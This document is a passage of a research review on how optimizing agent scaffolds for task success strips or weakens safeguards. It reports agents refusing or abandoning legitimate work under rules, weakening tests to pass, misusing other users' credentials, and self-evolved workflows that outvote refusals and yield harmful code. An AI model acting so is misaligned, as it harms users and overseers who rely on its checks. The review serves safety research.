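How much a safety feature lowers a benchmark score also depends on how precisely the task states what the user wants. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested a gate that lets a browser agent approve access only for what its task names, which leaves the gate almost nothing to infer. The authorized action went through in all 73 finished runs. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that defenses which restrict an agent's actions need a clean specification of what the agent is supposed to do, and that people typically leave details for the agent to work out. It tested ten defenses and found that most either gave up considerable task success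 or were insecure. Benchmarks with exact instructions may therefore understate how much permission checks would reduce task success in ordinary use.

### Refusals

*AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2027) provides the most informative measurement for refusals. Dai and Wang collected 461 records of coding agents misbehaving and distilled them into 15 written rules, such as not weakening a test to make it pass. A short guide loads only the rules relevant to the current instruction. The rules are text, so they don't change the agent's permissions or intercept its actions. Dai and Wang ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 new tasks, three times with the rules and three times without.

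Each task was a series of legitimate steps with one planted problem: an unsafe request, a missing file or command, or an ambiguous instruction. The agent was supposed to refuse or ask at that step and finish everything else. Three reviewers read all 600 runs. They could tell which runs had the rules, so their judgments weren't blind.

| Share of runs in which the agent | Without rules | With rules |
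|---|---|---|
| Did something abnormal, such as editing files outside the task | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Handled the planted problem correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| Finished all the legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Did everything right | 21.7% | 35.0% |

Across the 300 runs with the rules, the reviewers counted 129 safety gains and 32 adverse effects. Of the adverse effects, 25 were only lost legitimate work, 6 were new unsafe behavior, and 1 was both. Some legitimate work was also lost in 29 of the runs with safety gains, so the rules led to lost work in 55 runs in total. Typically, the agent stopped altogether after a refusal when the rest of the task was still safe to do. The rules added only 2.5% to the cost of a run and 4.1% to the number of tool calls.

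The same rules therefore look harmful or helpful depending on which row of the table a search uses as its score. Suppose a proposer deletes all the rules and a greedy gate compares the two versions on 40 tasks. If we treat the runs as independent, the formula for the greedy gate gives the deletion about a 70% chance of acceptance when the score counts only finished legitimate work, and about a 7% chance when it counts runs in which the agent did everything right. Some tasks are harder than others for both versions, which would push the two figures further apart. However, the seven-point drop in legitimate work was not statistically significant, so the true drop could be zero.

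Most capability benchmarks resemble the first kind of score, except that they don't plant problems. None of their tasks deserves a refusal, so an agent's refusal rules can only lower its score. *AgentAbstain* (2026) takes the other approach and defines whether the agent should act or abstain on each task, so an agent that always acts scores badly.

Even on a benchmark that includes attacks, a safety check may not raise the score if the model already resists them. Shavit ran a small live pilot with GPT-5.2, a newer model than the one in the logs. With no defense, GPT-5.2 followed the hidden instructions in 0 of 20 runs, so adding a defense could only lower the score on those tasks.

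### A safeguard that the tests contradict

A written rule can also lower an agent's score by leading it to build something the tests don't expect. Dhuri gave the four coding agents a 278-word rules file and tested them on small software projects, but hadn't noticed that two of the rules conflicted on these tasks. One required idempotency keys, which keep a repeated request from taking effect twice (charging a customer twice, for example). The other said to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks didn't ask for keys.

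Three agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, followed the rule about keys, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. It passed every test with a neutral file of the same length, so the content of the rules caused the loss, not the extra text. Dhuri ran each combination of agent, project and file only once, and the worst results came from four projects, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

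Protection against double charging may well be worth having in a payment system, but these tests didn't reward it, and the change lowered the score. Dhuri also looked for bugs that the rules might have prevented and found none in any version, with or without the file. A search scored on these tests would have gained points by deleting the rule, and the results would have included no evidence for keeping it.

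### Logs

None of these studies removed an agent's log and measured the change in score, so the effect of logging on the score is still an estimate. It should be close to zero when ordinary code writes the log, because the model doesn't use any steps or tokens on it. Logging also doesn't block legitimate actions or make the agent ask questions or refuse tasks. Shavit's plan check, which also runs as ordinary code, takes a median of 5.7 millionths of a second on each tool call.

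Keeping the record hurts benchmark performance more if the scaffold tells the model to write it. The nearest evidence comes from Dai and Wang's group of rules on output files and reports, which require the agent to report only what it can trace to evidence and to admit failed checks. The reviewers recorded 29 adverse effects for this group, more than for any other, but they recorded even more beneficial effects for it.

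So a log written by ordinary code is at risk mainly from drift, unless the agent can read the log and use it to avoid repeating its mistakes. In that case the search would tend to keep whatever helps the agent solve tasks, which may not include the details a human investigator would want.

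## Controlled experiments that delete safeguards one at a time

Whether a search drops a safety feature depends on the gate, the batch size and luck, as well as on how much the feature lowers the benchmark score. To test this directly, So and colleagues ran 393 of what they call stress loops. In each generation, the loop proposes deleting one randomly chosen safeguard and changes nothing else, and the gate accepts or rejects the deletion. Most loops ran for eight generations with batches of 40 tasks, about four of which contained a trap.

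Because the researchers plant the deletions, the loops show how a gate handles a proposed deletion but not how often a real proposer would suggest one.

### Two agents with four safeguards each

The credential agent works in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps and user accounts. It has 15 steps to write Python code that calls the apps. Of its four safeguards, AUTH names each credential's owner, VERIFY allows only noted credentials that match the requester's own, PROFILE has the agent check the account after login, and CAUTION forbids acting on anyone else's account. A run counts as harmful if the agent does anything as another user beyond logging in, or if that user's account has changed by the end.

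The clean-up agent works in OpsSim, a data structure in memory, so it can't damage real files. It must ask the owner (CONFIRM), keep to the ticket's entries (SCOPE), use admin rights only after a permission error and only on a specific path (LEASTPRIV), and rehearse any wildcard deletion (DRYRUN). A run counts as harmful if the agent deletes a protected entry, such as a lock that a running process holds.

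The credential trap comes from *Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which seven models received a memory where another user's working credential had replaced the requester's own. When the memory presented it as the user's record and didn't name the owner, the models used it in 80% to 94% of runs. With a milder wording, naming the owner cut misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1, which is why AUTH is such a strong safeguard. But with this safeguard, each model solved three to five fewer tasks when the memory held only correct credentials.

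The earlier paper also shows that task success is a poor indicator of this harm. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official check while using another user's access. In one of them, DeepSeek bought the requested earbuds with the other user's saved card and passed all nine tests.

### What each combination of safeguards prevents

Four safeguards make 16 possible combinations, including all four and none. Before drawing conclusions from the loops, So and colleagues measured the harm for each combination. With DeepSeek as the model, the credential agent's results fall into a few groups.

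| Safeguards left in the scaffold | Trap runs with misuse | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| AUTH and VERIFY, with or without the other two | 0% | 2 |
| AUTH but not VERIFY, with or without the other two | 0% | 1 |
| VERIFY but not AUTH, with or without the other two | 0.8% to 2.5% | 1 |
| PROFILE and CAUTION | 5.8% | 0 |
| CAUTION | 16.7% | 0 |
| PROFILE | 41.7% | 0 |
| None | 69.2% | 0 |

A scaffold counts as protected if the agent causes harm in at most 5% of trap runs. Its margin is the smallest number of further deletions that would leave it unprotected. The full set of safeguards has a margin of 2, because deleting AUTH and VERIFY leaves the scaffold unprotected even if every other safeguard stays. For this agent, the margin equals the number of those two safeguards that remain, so PROFILE and CAUTION don't affect it.

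A deletion is masked if the scaffold is protected both before and after it. Another safeguard still blocks the same harm, so even someone watching for harm sees no change. Of the 32 possible single deletions, 20 are masked, 8 turn a protected scaffold into an unprotected one, and 4 start from an unprotected scaffold.

One of the actual loops, which used a greedy gate, shows how this plays out.

| Generation | Accepted deletion | Safeguards left | Misuse in trap runs | Margin |
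|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | All four | 0% | 2 |
| 1 | PROFILE | AUTH, VERIFY, CAUTION | 0% | 2 |
| 2 | VERIFY | AUTH, CAUTION | 0% | 1 |
| 3 | AUTH | CAUTION | 16.7% | 0 |

Only the first two deletions are masked. In each of the remaining five generations, the loop proposed deleting CAUTION and the gate rejected the change. This gate did not check for harm, but one that did could easily have missed the third deletion too. With four traps in a batch and a 16.7% chance of misuse in each, about half of all batches would contain no misuse. On the final test, this scaffold had no misuse in 40 trap runs.

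To check that masking was not an accident of the tasks they had used, the researchers sorted the scaffolds on one group of tasks and measured harm on another. Deletions that left the scaffold protected added harm on 1.6% of trap tasks, compared with 42% for deletions that left it unprotected.

The results depend slightly on two measurement choices. PROFILE tells the agent to look at the account after logging in, and the audit counts this as misuse if the account belongs to someone else. If the audit ignores that call, PROFILE alone does nearly as well as VERIFY. PROFILE and CAUTION together are also just above the 5% line, and raising the line to 10% would give the full set a margin of 3. Neither change affects how many loops the greedy and significance gates lost.

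### Free safeguards and the luck of the batch

In AppWorld, the safeguards hardly affect DeepSeek's score. The gain from deleting one, in units of noise (z in the formula for the gate), never exceeded 1.09 for any of the 32 deletions, so whatever the loops lost there, they lost mostly through drift. The researchers ran six loops with each of these gates:

| Gate | Deletions accepted | Loops that ended unprotected | Average final margin |
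|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 21 of 44 (0.48) | 5 of 6 | 0.33 |
| Split-half: neither half of the batch may get worse, and one must improve | 19 of 43 (0.44) | 2 of 6 | 0.67 |
| Veto: greedy, but rejects the child if only the child causes harm on a trap in the batch | 16 of 48 (0.33) | 1 of 6 | 0.83 |
| Significance | 2 of 48 (0.04) | 0 of 6 | 1.83 |

In four of the five greedy failures, the search deleted every safeguard. The scaffold with no safeguards misused credentials in 47.5% of trap runs on the final test.

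The greedy gate also accepted 36% of edits that changed nothing, compared with 15 of 24 masked deletions (62.5%) at the same parents. The masked deletions came with an average gain of about five points on the batch, which is too small to distinguish from noise in a single comparison but would still make acceptance more likely. So the losses in AppWorld are not due to chance alone.

The pattern held when other models ran the agent. With GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, 4 of 6 greedy loops ended unprotected and no significance loops did. With Qwen3-30B, a smaller open-weight model from Alibaba, the counts were 5 and none. These runs all come from one research group and use the same random order of proposals, so they are less independent than three separate experiments would be.

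A significance gate can reject edits that help, so a developer might still prefer the greedy gate. The researchers replayed two edits that had improved the credential agent. With batches of 40, the significance gate accepted a 7.5-point improvement 8% of the time, while the greedy gate accepted it 96% of the time. The significance gate accepted a 27.5-point improvement 91% of the time. *SAGE* (2026) proposes the same kind of gate for ordinary use in agents that rewrite their own skills. In one of its settings, the gate reduces to the same McNemar test, and it adds a cap on how many tasks an edit may break.

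### Checking for harm

The veto gate tested for harm, and its batches showed new harm in 14 of the 18 deletions that left the agent unprotected, but in only 2 of the 29 masked ones. In a much larger audit, So and colleagues then used 120 trap runs for every scaffold that the greedy rule would have accepted. No loop ended unprotected, but five of the six final scaffolds still had a margin of 1, so one more deletion would have exposed them.

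Even without masking, a search can lose safeguards unnoticed. In a variant of OpsSim, each of four kinds of trap had exactly one safeguard that blocked it, so every deletion exposed the agent to some kind of trap. The greedy gate lost safeguards in all six loops, and the veto gate lost them in five. The veto gate accepted six deletions, none of which caused visible harm in its batch, because a batch with about four traps often contains none of the kind that the deleted safeguard blocked. Raising the share of traps from 10% to 30% and then 50% reduced the veto gate's losses from five loops to two and then one. The 120-run audit rejected all 23 deletions that the greedy gate had accepted and kept every safeguard.

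The significance gate accepted none of 48 deletions in this variant, although it did not measure harm. Deleting these safeguards did not raise the score enough for the gate to detect an improvement.

### Costly safeguards

OpsSim with a limit of three steps is the opposite of AppWorld. With all four safeguards, DeepSeek solved 30% of the ordinary tickets, and with none it solved all of them. The other models in the loops solved between 0% and 50% with the full set and everything without it. (Claude Haiku solved every ticket with the safeguards in place but caused harm in 70% of trap runs, so it presumably wasn't following them. The researchers ran no loops with it.)

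For DeepSeek, Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, CONFIRM was the only safeguard that was enough on its own, and deleting it produced a large gain. The significance gate accepted that deletion all six times it came up with DeepSeek and all six with Sol, but only three of eight times with Luna. Across the stress loops in both environments, the significance gate accepted 46 of the 92 deletions that produced a real gain (z of at least 1.645) and about 2% of deletions with a z below 1. The greedy gate accepted 86% of the deletions that produced a real gain.

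With DeepSeek, the significance gate ended unprotected in 7 of 12 loops with three steps and 2 of 12 with four, compared with 11 and 5 for the greedy gate. The significance gate's two failures with four steps are a little odd, since the safeguards had not lowered the score in that setting during calibration. In both cases, the loop deleted CONFIRM after a batch in which the parent solved only 16 or 25 of the 40 tasks and the child solved nearly all of them. A safeguard can lower the score substantially in some runs even when calibration showed no loss.

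The three-step and four-step versions differ in the penalty for several safeguards at once. To vary the penalty for CONFIRM alone, the researchers used the four-step version in which the simulated owner leaves some questions unanswered. Each row has six loops per gate.

| Success lost to the safeguards | Greedy loops unprotected | Significance loops unprotected | Times the significance gate deleted CONFIRM when it was the last protection |
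|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5 | 0 | 0 of 11 |
| 3 points | 4 | 0 | 0 of 11 |
| 8 points | 5 | 1 | 1 of 7 |
| 15 points | 3 | 6 | 6 of 8 |
| 32 points | 5 | 4 | 4 of 4 |

The greedy gate's results don't follow how much a safeguard lowers the score, which is expected because this gate loses safeguards by chance anyway. The significance gate protects the scaffold when the safeguard lowers the score by up to about 8 points and fails at 15, which fits the simulator's estimate of 9 points for batches of this size. In the last row, the gate accepted the fatal deletion every time it came up, and failures dropped from six to four only because it never came up in the other two loops. The drop is therefore not evidence that a safeguard is safer when it lowers the score a lot.

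SAGE's cap on broken tasks probably wouldn't help here, because deleting CONFIRM broke no tasks in calibration.

### Larger batches

So and colleagues predicted that larger batches would let a significance gate delete safeguards that lower the score less, and tested this with three batch sizes. The table gives the number of loops, out of six, that ended unprotected.

| Success lost to the safeguards | 20 tasks | 40 tasks | 120 tasks |
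|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | not run | 0 | 5 |
| 8 points | not run | 1 | 5 |
| 15 points | 0 | 6 | not run |

The bottom row shows the paper's clearest result. Its two cells differ only in batch size, but one gate kept every scaffold protected and the other kept none protected.

CONFIRM lowers the score on ordinary tickets by 15 points because the owner stays silent on 9 of the 60. A batch of 20 tasks contains about three of those nine tickets, and a batch of 40 contains five or six. The child solves each of them and the parent fails, but McNemar's test needs at least five such wins before it can accept any change. The smaller batch therefore protects CONFIRM only because it is too small to show that CONFIRM lowers the score. It would be just as likely to miss a useful improvement of the same size.

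The results for 120 tasks are weaker evidence. The pool has only 60 tasks of each kind, so these batches were drawn with repetition and contained about 50 different ordinary tasks. The test counted each repeat as new evidence. If it had counted each task once, 4 of the 10 accepted deletions would have failed, including three in the loops where the safeguards lowered the score by 3 points. The researchers say their claim rests on the comparison between 20 and 40 tasks, which were drawn without repetition.

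### The same scaffold with a different model

A scaffold can stay in use after the model used in its search is replaced. The 27 AppWorld loops with DeepSeek ended in 11 different scaffolds, and the researchers ran each with other models. Their main comparison includes only scaffolds that were still protected under DeepSeek, so any new harm with another model comes from the loss of backup protection.

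With Qwen3-30B, scaffolds from the significance gate misused credentials in 0.4% of trap runs, compared with 30% for scaffolds from the other gates. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, the gap was 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2 to 29. With Luna and Sol, the gap was 2.5 points, and the intervals reached zero.

The results for individual scaffolds are more informative than these averages:

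| Safeguards left | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0% | 17.5% | 0% | 0% |
| AUTH and CAUTION | 0% | 22.5% | 0% | 0% |
| AUTH | 22.5% | 37.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| VERIFY | 57.5% | 32.5% | 5% | 0% |
| CAUTION | 45% | 55% | 2.5% | 0% |
| None | 60% | 45% | 60% | 70% |

For the two stronger models, almost any single safeguard is enough, and having none is disastrous. Removing redundant safeguards therefore does little harm until the last one is gone, which happened in 8 of the 27 loops. Qwen3-30B depends mainly on AUTH. Scaffolds that kept AUTH and at least one other safeguard led to misuse in 2 of 200 runs, compared with 89 of 200 for scaffolds without AUTH. VERIFY works as well as AUTH for DeepSeek, so a loop that runs on DeepSeek can swap one for the other without any visible change, but the swap makes a large difference for Qwen3-30B.

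This also limits how useful the margin is to a developer, because it counts the backups that work for the model in the loop, and another model may not use them. Across the 11 scaffolds, the margin under DeepSeek had a rank correlation of 0.65 with harm under Qwen3-30B.

It is unclear how much this result matters in practice, because both Qwen models solve only about 5% of the ordinary AppWorld tasks, and nobody would deploy an agent that fails that often. Qwen3-30B ran out of steps in most runs, but it probably wasn't just trying credentials at random, because it ran out of steps just as often with the full set of safeguards and caused no harm there. Still, the experiments don't include the case that would worry a developer most, which is a model that is good enough to deploy but depends on one particular safeguard.

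Safeguards can survive a change of model. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes a search that selects scaffolds for resisting injected instructions. A scaffold the search built around GPT-4o-mini cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 32.1% to 0.9%. *SafeEvolve* (2026) also found that safety scaffolds carried over between models, but the benefit was smallest for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, which may not have followed the guidance reliably. Unlike the stress loops, both searches rewarded safety, which favored scaffolds with protections. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a framework paper, recommends testing evolved scaffolds on at least two model families or sizes and switching off the new parts one at a time.

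### How much weight the loops can bear

The planted deletions are the largest limitation. Every generation of a stress loop presents the gate with a deletion, whereas DeepSeek weakened a safeguard in at most a quarter of the edits it wrote itself. According to So and colleagues, the loops are meant to show how gates respond to such pressure, and the runs with freely written edits, including three with GEPA, are case studies. The loops also never propose restoring a safeguard. If they did, a greedy gate would sometimes accept the return of one that doesn't lower the score.

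The experiments also cover a narrow range of harms and safeguards. Each environment has one kind of harm and four written rules. None of the eight safeguards is a log or a code-enforced permission check, so the loops provide no direct evidence about either. The traps are also harsher than ordinary use. When *Whose Credential Is It?* let agents retrieve notes from a store shared by 99 users, DeepSeek acted on someone else's credential in 0 to 3 of 60 runs, depending on the wording.

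The researchers wrote down 177 predictions before the runs that would test them. Of these, 113 held, 9 held in part, 49 failed, and 6 could not be scored. This is an unusual amount of disclosure, but more than a quarter of the predictions failed, which should lower confidence in the finer details. Most of the failed predictions behind the main claims had the direction right but the size wrong. For example, the researchers expected losses under the significance gate to rise steadily with cost, but the losses were 0, 0, 1, 6 and 4. All seven predictions about other batch sizes and shares of traps held.

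The simulator's record is also mixed. In AppWorld, it predicted single decisions slightly worse than a baseline that assumes no edit has any effect, as one would expect if drift dominates there, but it predicted whole loops better than that baseline. In OpsSim with three steps, where deletions have real effects, it beat the baseline on single decisions too.

No independent group appears to have repeated the stress loops yet. The nearest outside evidence is *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026), which studied scaffold updates that were each safe and useful alone. On three safety benchmarks, it found 43 pairs of updates that produced unsafe behavior together, and 18 groups of three that did so even though no pair within them did. Deleting AUTH and deleting VERIFY form such a pair in a scaffold that also has CAUTION. Either deletion is harmless alone, but after both, the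 agent misuses credentials in a sixth of trap runs. The 2026 paper supports the idea that checking each change separately can miss a danger, but it did not test whether a search that scores only task success would pick those combinations.

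## Optimizers and self-revising agents scored only on task success

When researchers don't plant the deletions themselves, language models mostly loosen the wording of safety rules or add instructions and steps that work against them. Whether the safety feature is still in the scaffold is therefore a separate question from whether the agent still behaves as safely as before. In several cases, the feature remained but the agent behaved less safely.

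### Checks that become conditional

In 18 further loops, So and colleagues let DeepSeek rewrite the text of the credential agent's scaffold however it liked. Each generation tested two candidates, and the loop kept the first one that passed the gate. DeepSeek was instructed to make the scaffold cheaper, so the set-up was not quite neutral. Only eight of the loops used a gate based solely on task success (three greedy, three split-half and two significance gates). The other ten gave safety text some extra protection.

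All three greedy loops weakened their safety text. Their final scaffolds solved 60% of ordinary tasks on the final test, compared with 40% for the starting scaffold. They caused no misuse with DeepSeek, but misused credentials in 8.3% of trap runs with Qwen3-30B. The two significance loops kept their safety text at full strength, solved 67.5% of ordinary tasks, and caused no misuse with either model. Two loops are too few to tell which gate is better, but they show that this agent could improve substantially without looser safety rules.

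The loops tested 42 edits that touched safety text, and the gates accepted ten. So and colleagues ran all 42 again, each against its parent, on 20 ordinary tasks that the loops had never used. A judge model marked the edits that relaxed a check, and the researchers read the ten accepted ones to confirm its verdicts. Seven of those ten relaxed a check:

| Accepted edit | Gain on the gate's batch (points) | Gain on new tasks (points) |
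|---|---|---|
| Look up the requester's credentials once, then skip repeated account checks | +17.5 | +10 |
| Make the identity check after login conditional | +17.5 | +10 |
| Validate credentials in one batch and skip repeated identity checks | +2.5 | +10 |
| Use the requester's credentials once and skip the check at each login | +15 | −10 |
| Match credentials to accounts once instead of at every login | +17.5 | +17.5 |
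| Fold credential verification into the login code | +2.5 | +5 |
| Streamline credential verification | +7.5 | +15 |

The ten accepted edits gained an average of 7.5 points on the new tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 16.3. The researchers had predicted a gain of at most 3 points. They conclude that selection also acts within a safeguard, by removing the parts that lower the score.

The counts suggest that the relaxed checks came more from the proposer, DeepSeek, than from the gates. Of the 42 proposed edits, 29 relaxed a check. The gates accepted these at nearly the same rate as the others, 7 of 29 (24%) against 3 of 13 (23%). Most accepted edits relaxed a check because most proposed edits did, which is unsurprising from a proposer told to cut costs. The seven accepted edits that relaxed a check gained slightly more on new tasks than the other three (8.2 points against 5.8), but the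 samples are small. Several edits also combined a looser check with a real time-saver, such as fetching all the passwords at once, so the looser check may not be what raised the score.

Five of the seven relaxed PROFILE, which adds an extra call after each login and so is the obvious thing to trim. When used as the agent's only safeguard, the rewrite that limits the check to notes of doubtful ownership allowed misuse in 63% of trap runs, compared with 38% for the original wording.

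Repeated loosening can also end in a safeguard being deleted. In the final scaffolds of these loops, So and colleagues found five weakened safeguards and four removed ones. They could no longer extract a testable rule from five of the nine. They gave the agent each damaged safeguard on its own, and where a testable rule remained, misuse was 19 points higher than with the original wording (interval 8 to 31). The true gap is probably larger, because the audit's treatment of PROFILE makes the original wording look worse than it is.

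None of this damage showed up with the model that ran the loops. The damaged scaffolds caused no misuse with DeepSeek, Luna or Sol, but with Qwen3-30B they caused misuse in 5.7% of runs, compared with none for the starting scaffold.

### Rules left intact and a new instruction beside them

GEPA, the prompt optimizer, was not instructed to save money when So and colleagues ran it on the credential agent. They used the published library unmodified and ran it three times, with a budget of 800 scored task runs each time. They divided the scaffold's text into four parts: a header for the notes, the template that prints each stored login, the credential rules, and a list of task tips that started out empty. Only solved tasks counted toward the score, and the optimizer received no results from the misuse audit.

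The optimizer, GEPA, did not remove a safety feature. All three final scaffolds contained the credential rules word for word. GEPA proposed 45 rewrites of those rules and kept seven in its candidate pool, but none of the seven was in a winning scaffold. The judge model flagged 17 of the 45 as weakening a check. When the researchers read those 17, they found that 13 replaced VERIFY with a stricter rule and only two loosened a check. GEPA kept neither of those two.

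The note template caused the damage. In two of the runs, GEPA turned a line that listed a stored login into an instruction to use it. One of these instructions read "Use these exact credentials to authenticate to {app} as {owner} whenever needed." This is good advice except in a trap task. The line still names the owner, so the judge marked AUTH as intact.

| Run | Tasks solved in validation, start → final | Ordinary tasks solved in the final test | Parts changed | Misuse with Qwen3-30B |
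|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.4% → 44.4% | 42.5% | None | 0 of 40 runs |
| 2 | 14.8% → 25.9% | 35.0% | Header, template | 2 of 40 runs |
| 3 | 33.3% → 55.6% | 45.0% | Header, template, tips | 5 of 40 runs |

The starting scaffold solved 40% of the ordinary tasks in the final test and caused no misuse in 80 runs with Qwen3-30B. With DeepSeek, none of the three final scaffolds caused any misuse, because DeepSeek followed the credential rules even when the template conflicted with them.

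This is weak evidence for a general claim about optimizers. Five cases of misuse in 40 runs against none in 80 would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.003) if every run were independent. But the five came from only 3 of the 20 trap tasks, and a test that counts tasks instead of runs gives p = 0.125. The new template is also only the likely cause, because So and colleagues didn't test it by itself.

In these runs, GEPA's validation gains of up to 22 points disappeared in the final test. GEPA first compares each edited scaffold with its parent on only four tasks and accepts any gain. When different runs scored the same starting scaffold on the same validation tasks, the results agreed in 24 of 28 cases. If the disagreements fall either way equally often, a scaffold will beat an exact copy of itself on four tasks about 21% of the time. GEPA kept 33 of its 181 valid proposals, or 18%, so this first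 filter accepted edits about as often as it would have accepted exact copies. The instruction to log in with stored credentials may well have entered the scaffold by chance, without ever helping the agent.

### Extra attempts that outvote a refusal

An agent can stop refusing harmful requests even if the search never touches a refusal rule. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied AFlow, which writes an agent's workflow as code and uses Monte Carlo tree search to find better versions, based on the results of running each one. They ran 20 iterations on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with tests. Before and after the search, they gave the agent requests for harmful code from the RedCode-Gen benchmark.

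The agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The share of requests that produced the harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, so nearly all the lost refusals became successful attacks.

The workflow the search selected generates three answers to every problem and combines them. This helps on programming problems because a mistake in one attempt may not recur in the others. With a harmful request, however, if the combining step picks code over a refusal, the agent refuses only when all three attempts do. If each attempt independently has a 36.3% chance of refusing, all three would refuse in 0.363³, or 4.8%, of cases. The measured refusal rate was 5.6%.

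The match is suggestive, but the calculation assumes the model's refusals are close to random from one attempt to the next. If the model always refused the same third of requests, three attempts would not reduce refusals. The evolved workflow may also word its prompts differently, which could lower refusals further. Separating these effects would require running the three-attempt workflow with a rule that a single refusal is final.

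The selection argument doesn't describe this case well, because the search had no refusals to remove on HumanEval. Instead, the search added a step that raised the score on harmless problems, and that step happens to work like code that retries a request until the model complies. Someone checking the scaffold for missing safeguards would find nothing wrong.

### Secure code from a search that rewards working code

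The same question arises for agents that write software, where the harm is in the code they produce. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) score each program separately as functional if it passes the tests and as secure if it withstands a prepared exploit that the agent never sees. The starting scaffold was a plain agent with tools for reading and writing files and running commands. It had no special security features, so the experiment measures only a change in behavior, not the loss of such features.

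Yu and colleagues propose a search that optimizes both scores together, and they compare it with other methods, including Meta-Harness scored on functionality alone. They ran Meta-Harness from its released code, using Gemini 3.6 Flash both to propose scaffolds and to solve tasks. On each benchmark they used one group of tasks for the search and two for testing, one of which deliberately differed from the search tasks. For SecRepoBench, that group contained crash types absent from the search tasks.

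| Benchmark | Tasks in each group | Change in security on the search tasks | Change in security on the shifted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecRepoBench (filling in missing code in C and C++ projects) | 30 | +3.3 points | −3.4 points |
| BaxBench (writing complete backend applications) | 28 | +3.6 points | −7.1 points |

All changes are relative to the starting scaffold. Yu and colleagues report that the functionality-only search retained −103% of its security gain on one benchmark and −197% on the other. These percentages make the result look much firmer than it is, because one task is worth 3.3 points in a set of 30 and 3.6 in a set of 28. The search made about one more task secure on each set of search tasks, then lost about one shifted task on SecRepoBench and two on BaxBench.

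Even if no task had improved, two losses and no wins would occur by chance a quarter of the time if wins and losses were equally likely. The researchers averaged over three runs, which reduces the randomness of individual runs, but the sample is still only 28 tasks. They also dropped tasks from a run when the testing infrastructure failed, so some averages cover slightly fewer tasks.

Much of the loss comes from the shift itself. The comparison searches that rewarded security also kept at most about a third of their gains on the shifted tasks, and in one case none. A search that ignores security has smaller security gains before the shift, which helps explain why it ends up at or below the level of the starting scaffold.

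On familiar tasks, rewarding only functionality seems to have helped security a little. In a separate comparison on SecRepoBench, Yu and colleagues accepted a change only if it raised functional success. The share of functional programs rose from 66.7% to 73.3%, the share of secure programs from 56.7% to 60.0%, and the share that were both from 46.7% to 56.7%, a gain of three tasks out of 30. Good engineering habits presumably improve both scores, and the two conflict less here than a confirmation step conflicts with a step limit.

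A larger comparison provides modest evidence of the opposite. A scaffold evolved to maximize its score on the search tasks produced functional and secure code on 35.0% of the 60 held-out tasks, compared with 43.3% for the starting scaffold, a loss of about five tasks. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that an agent with only functional feedback writes plausible code, declares the job finished and stops, without adding protections such as a bounds check (code that keeps a program from reading or writing past the end of its memory). This is a failure to acquire a safety habit rather than the loss of one.

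Scaffold search can also improve safety when safety is its target. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that AgentBreeder, Rosser and Foerster's evolutionary search for safe multi-agent scaffolds, achieved a 79.4% safety uplift. This figure doesn't measure how a search for capability would affect safety. It is consistent, though, with a test of 750 tasks for embodied agents, also cited in the paper, in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did. If the scaffold has that much influence, a search that ignores safety could plausibly make an agent much safer or much less safe.

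### Agents that write their own lessons

Some agents revise themselves without any search loop or acceptance gate. They do a task, get feedback, and write what they learned into their own memory, rules or tools. Task success still drives the changes, because the feedback is based on whether they completed the task.

One such agent, SE-Agent, distills strategies from its past attempts at coding problems. Shao and colleagues ran it on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, then tested it on RedCode-Gen's requests for harmful code with and without the accumulated strategies. With the strategies, refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4% of requests, and successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the other 25% of cases, the agent neither refused nor produced the harmful code.

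This scaffold lost nothing either, since its memory started out empty. The strategies are advice about fixing software, yet they made the model far more willing to write harmful code. The comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came from the strategies' content and how much from filling the context with any coding material.

A second experiment by Shao and colleagues shows more clearly how feedback can mislead an agent. They filled an agent's memory with past cases, each with an action and the feedback it received, and then gave it a new request. In one case, a medical assistant whose record favored reassurance told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each chose the action that had succeeded before, against the user's or company's interest, in more than 60% of the cases. The researchers wrote these 40 cases themselves, so the result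 tests how models respond to such a memory. They report similar results when the agent built up its memory through simulated conversations.

### What SEABench measures

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) argue in *SEABENCH* that comparing an agent before and after it evolves, as the earlier study did, doesn't show that the agent's own updates caused a particular failure, because a model may fail a test by chance or for unrelated reasons. They therefore built pairs of agents that differ only in whether they can revise themselves, and traced each failure back to an update.

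The agent acts as a personal assistant in a simulation with 89 files of a fictional user's email, calendars, finances and health records. It first does five "evolution" tasks, with up to three attempts at each. After each attempt, it receives a judge model's assessment of how well it completed the task. Between attempts, it can revise one part of its scaffold (its rules, the way it handles memory, or its tools). Then the revisions stop and the agent faces five safety tests, each of which it can complete safely. A separate judgment scores its safety, but the agent never sees that score. There are 48 such sequences, and the researchers ran them with Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

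The headline result is that the agents that revised themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the agents that didn't failed none. The self-revising agents also completed more of the tests, 47.2% against 35.7%. The zero is partly a product of the way Das and colleagues chose the tests:

1. For each sequence, they wrote 12 candidate safety tests and ran the unrevised agent on all of them. They kept five that it completed safely.
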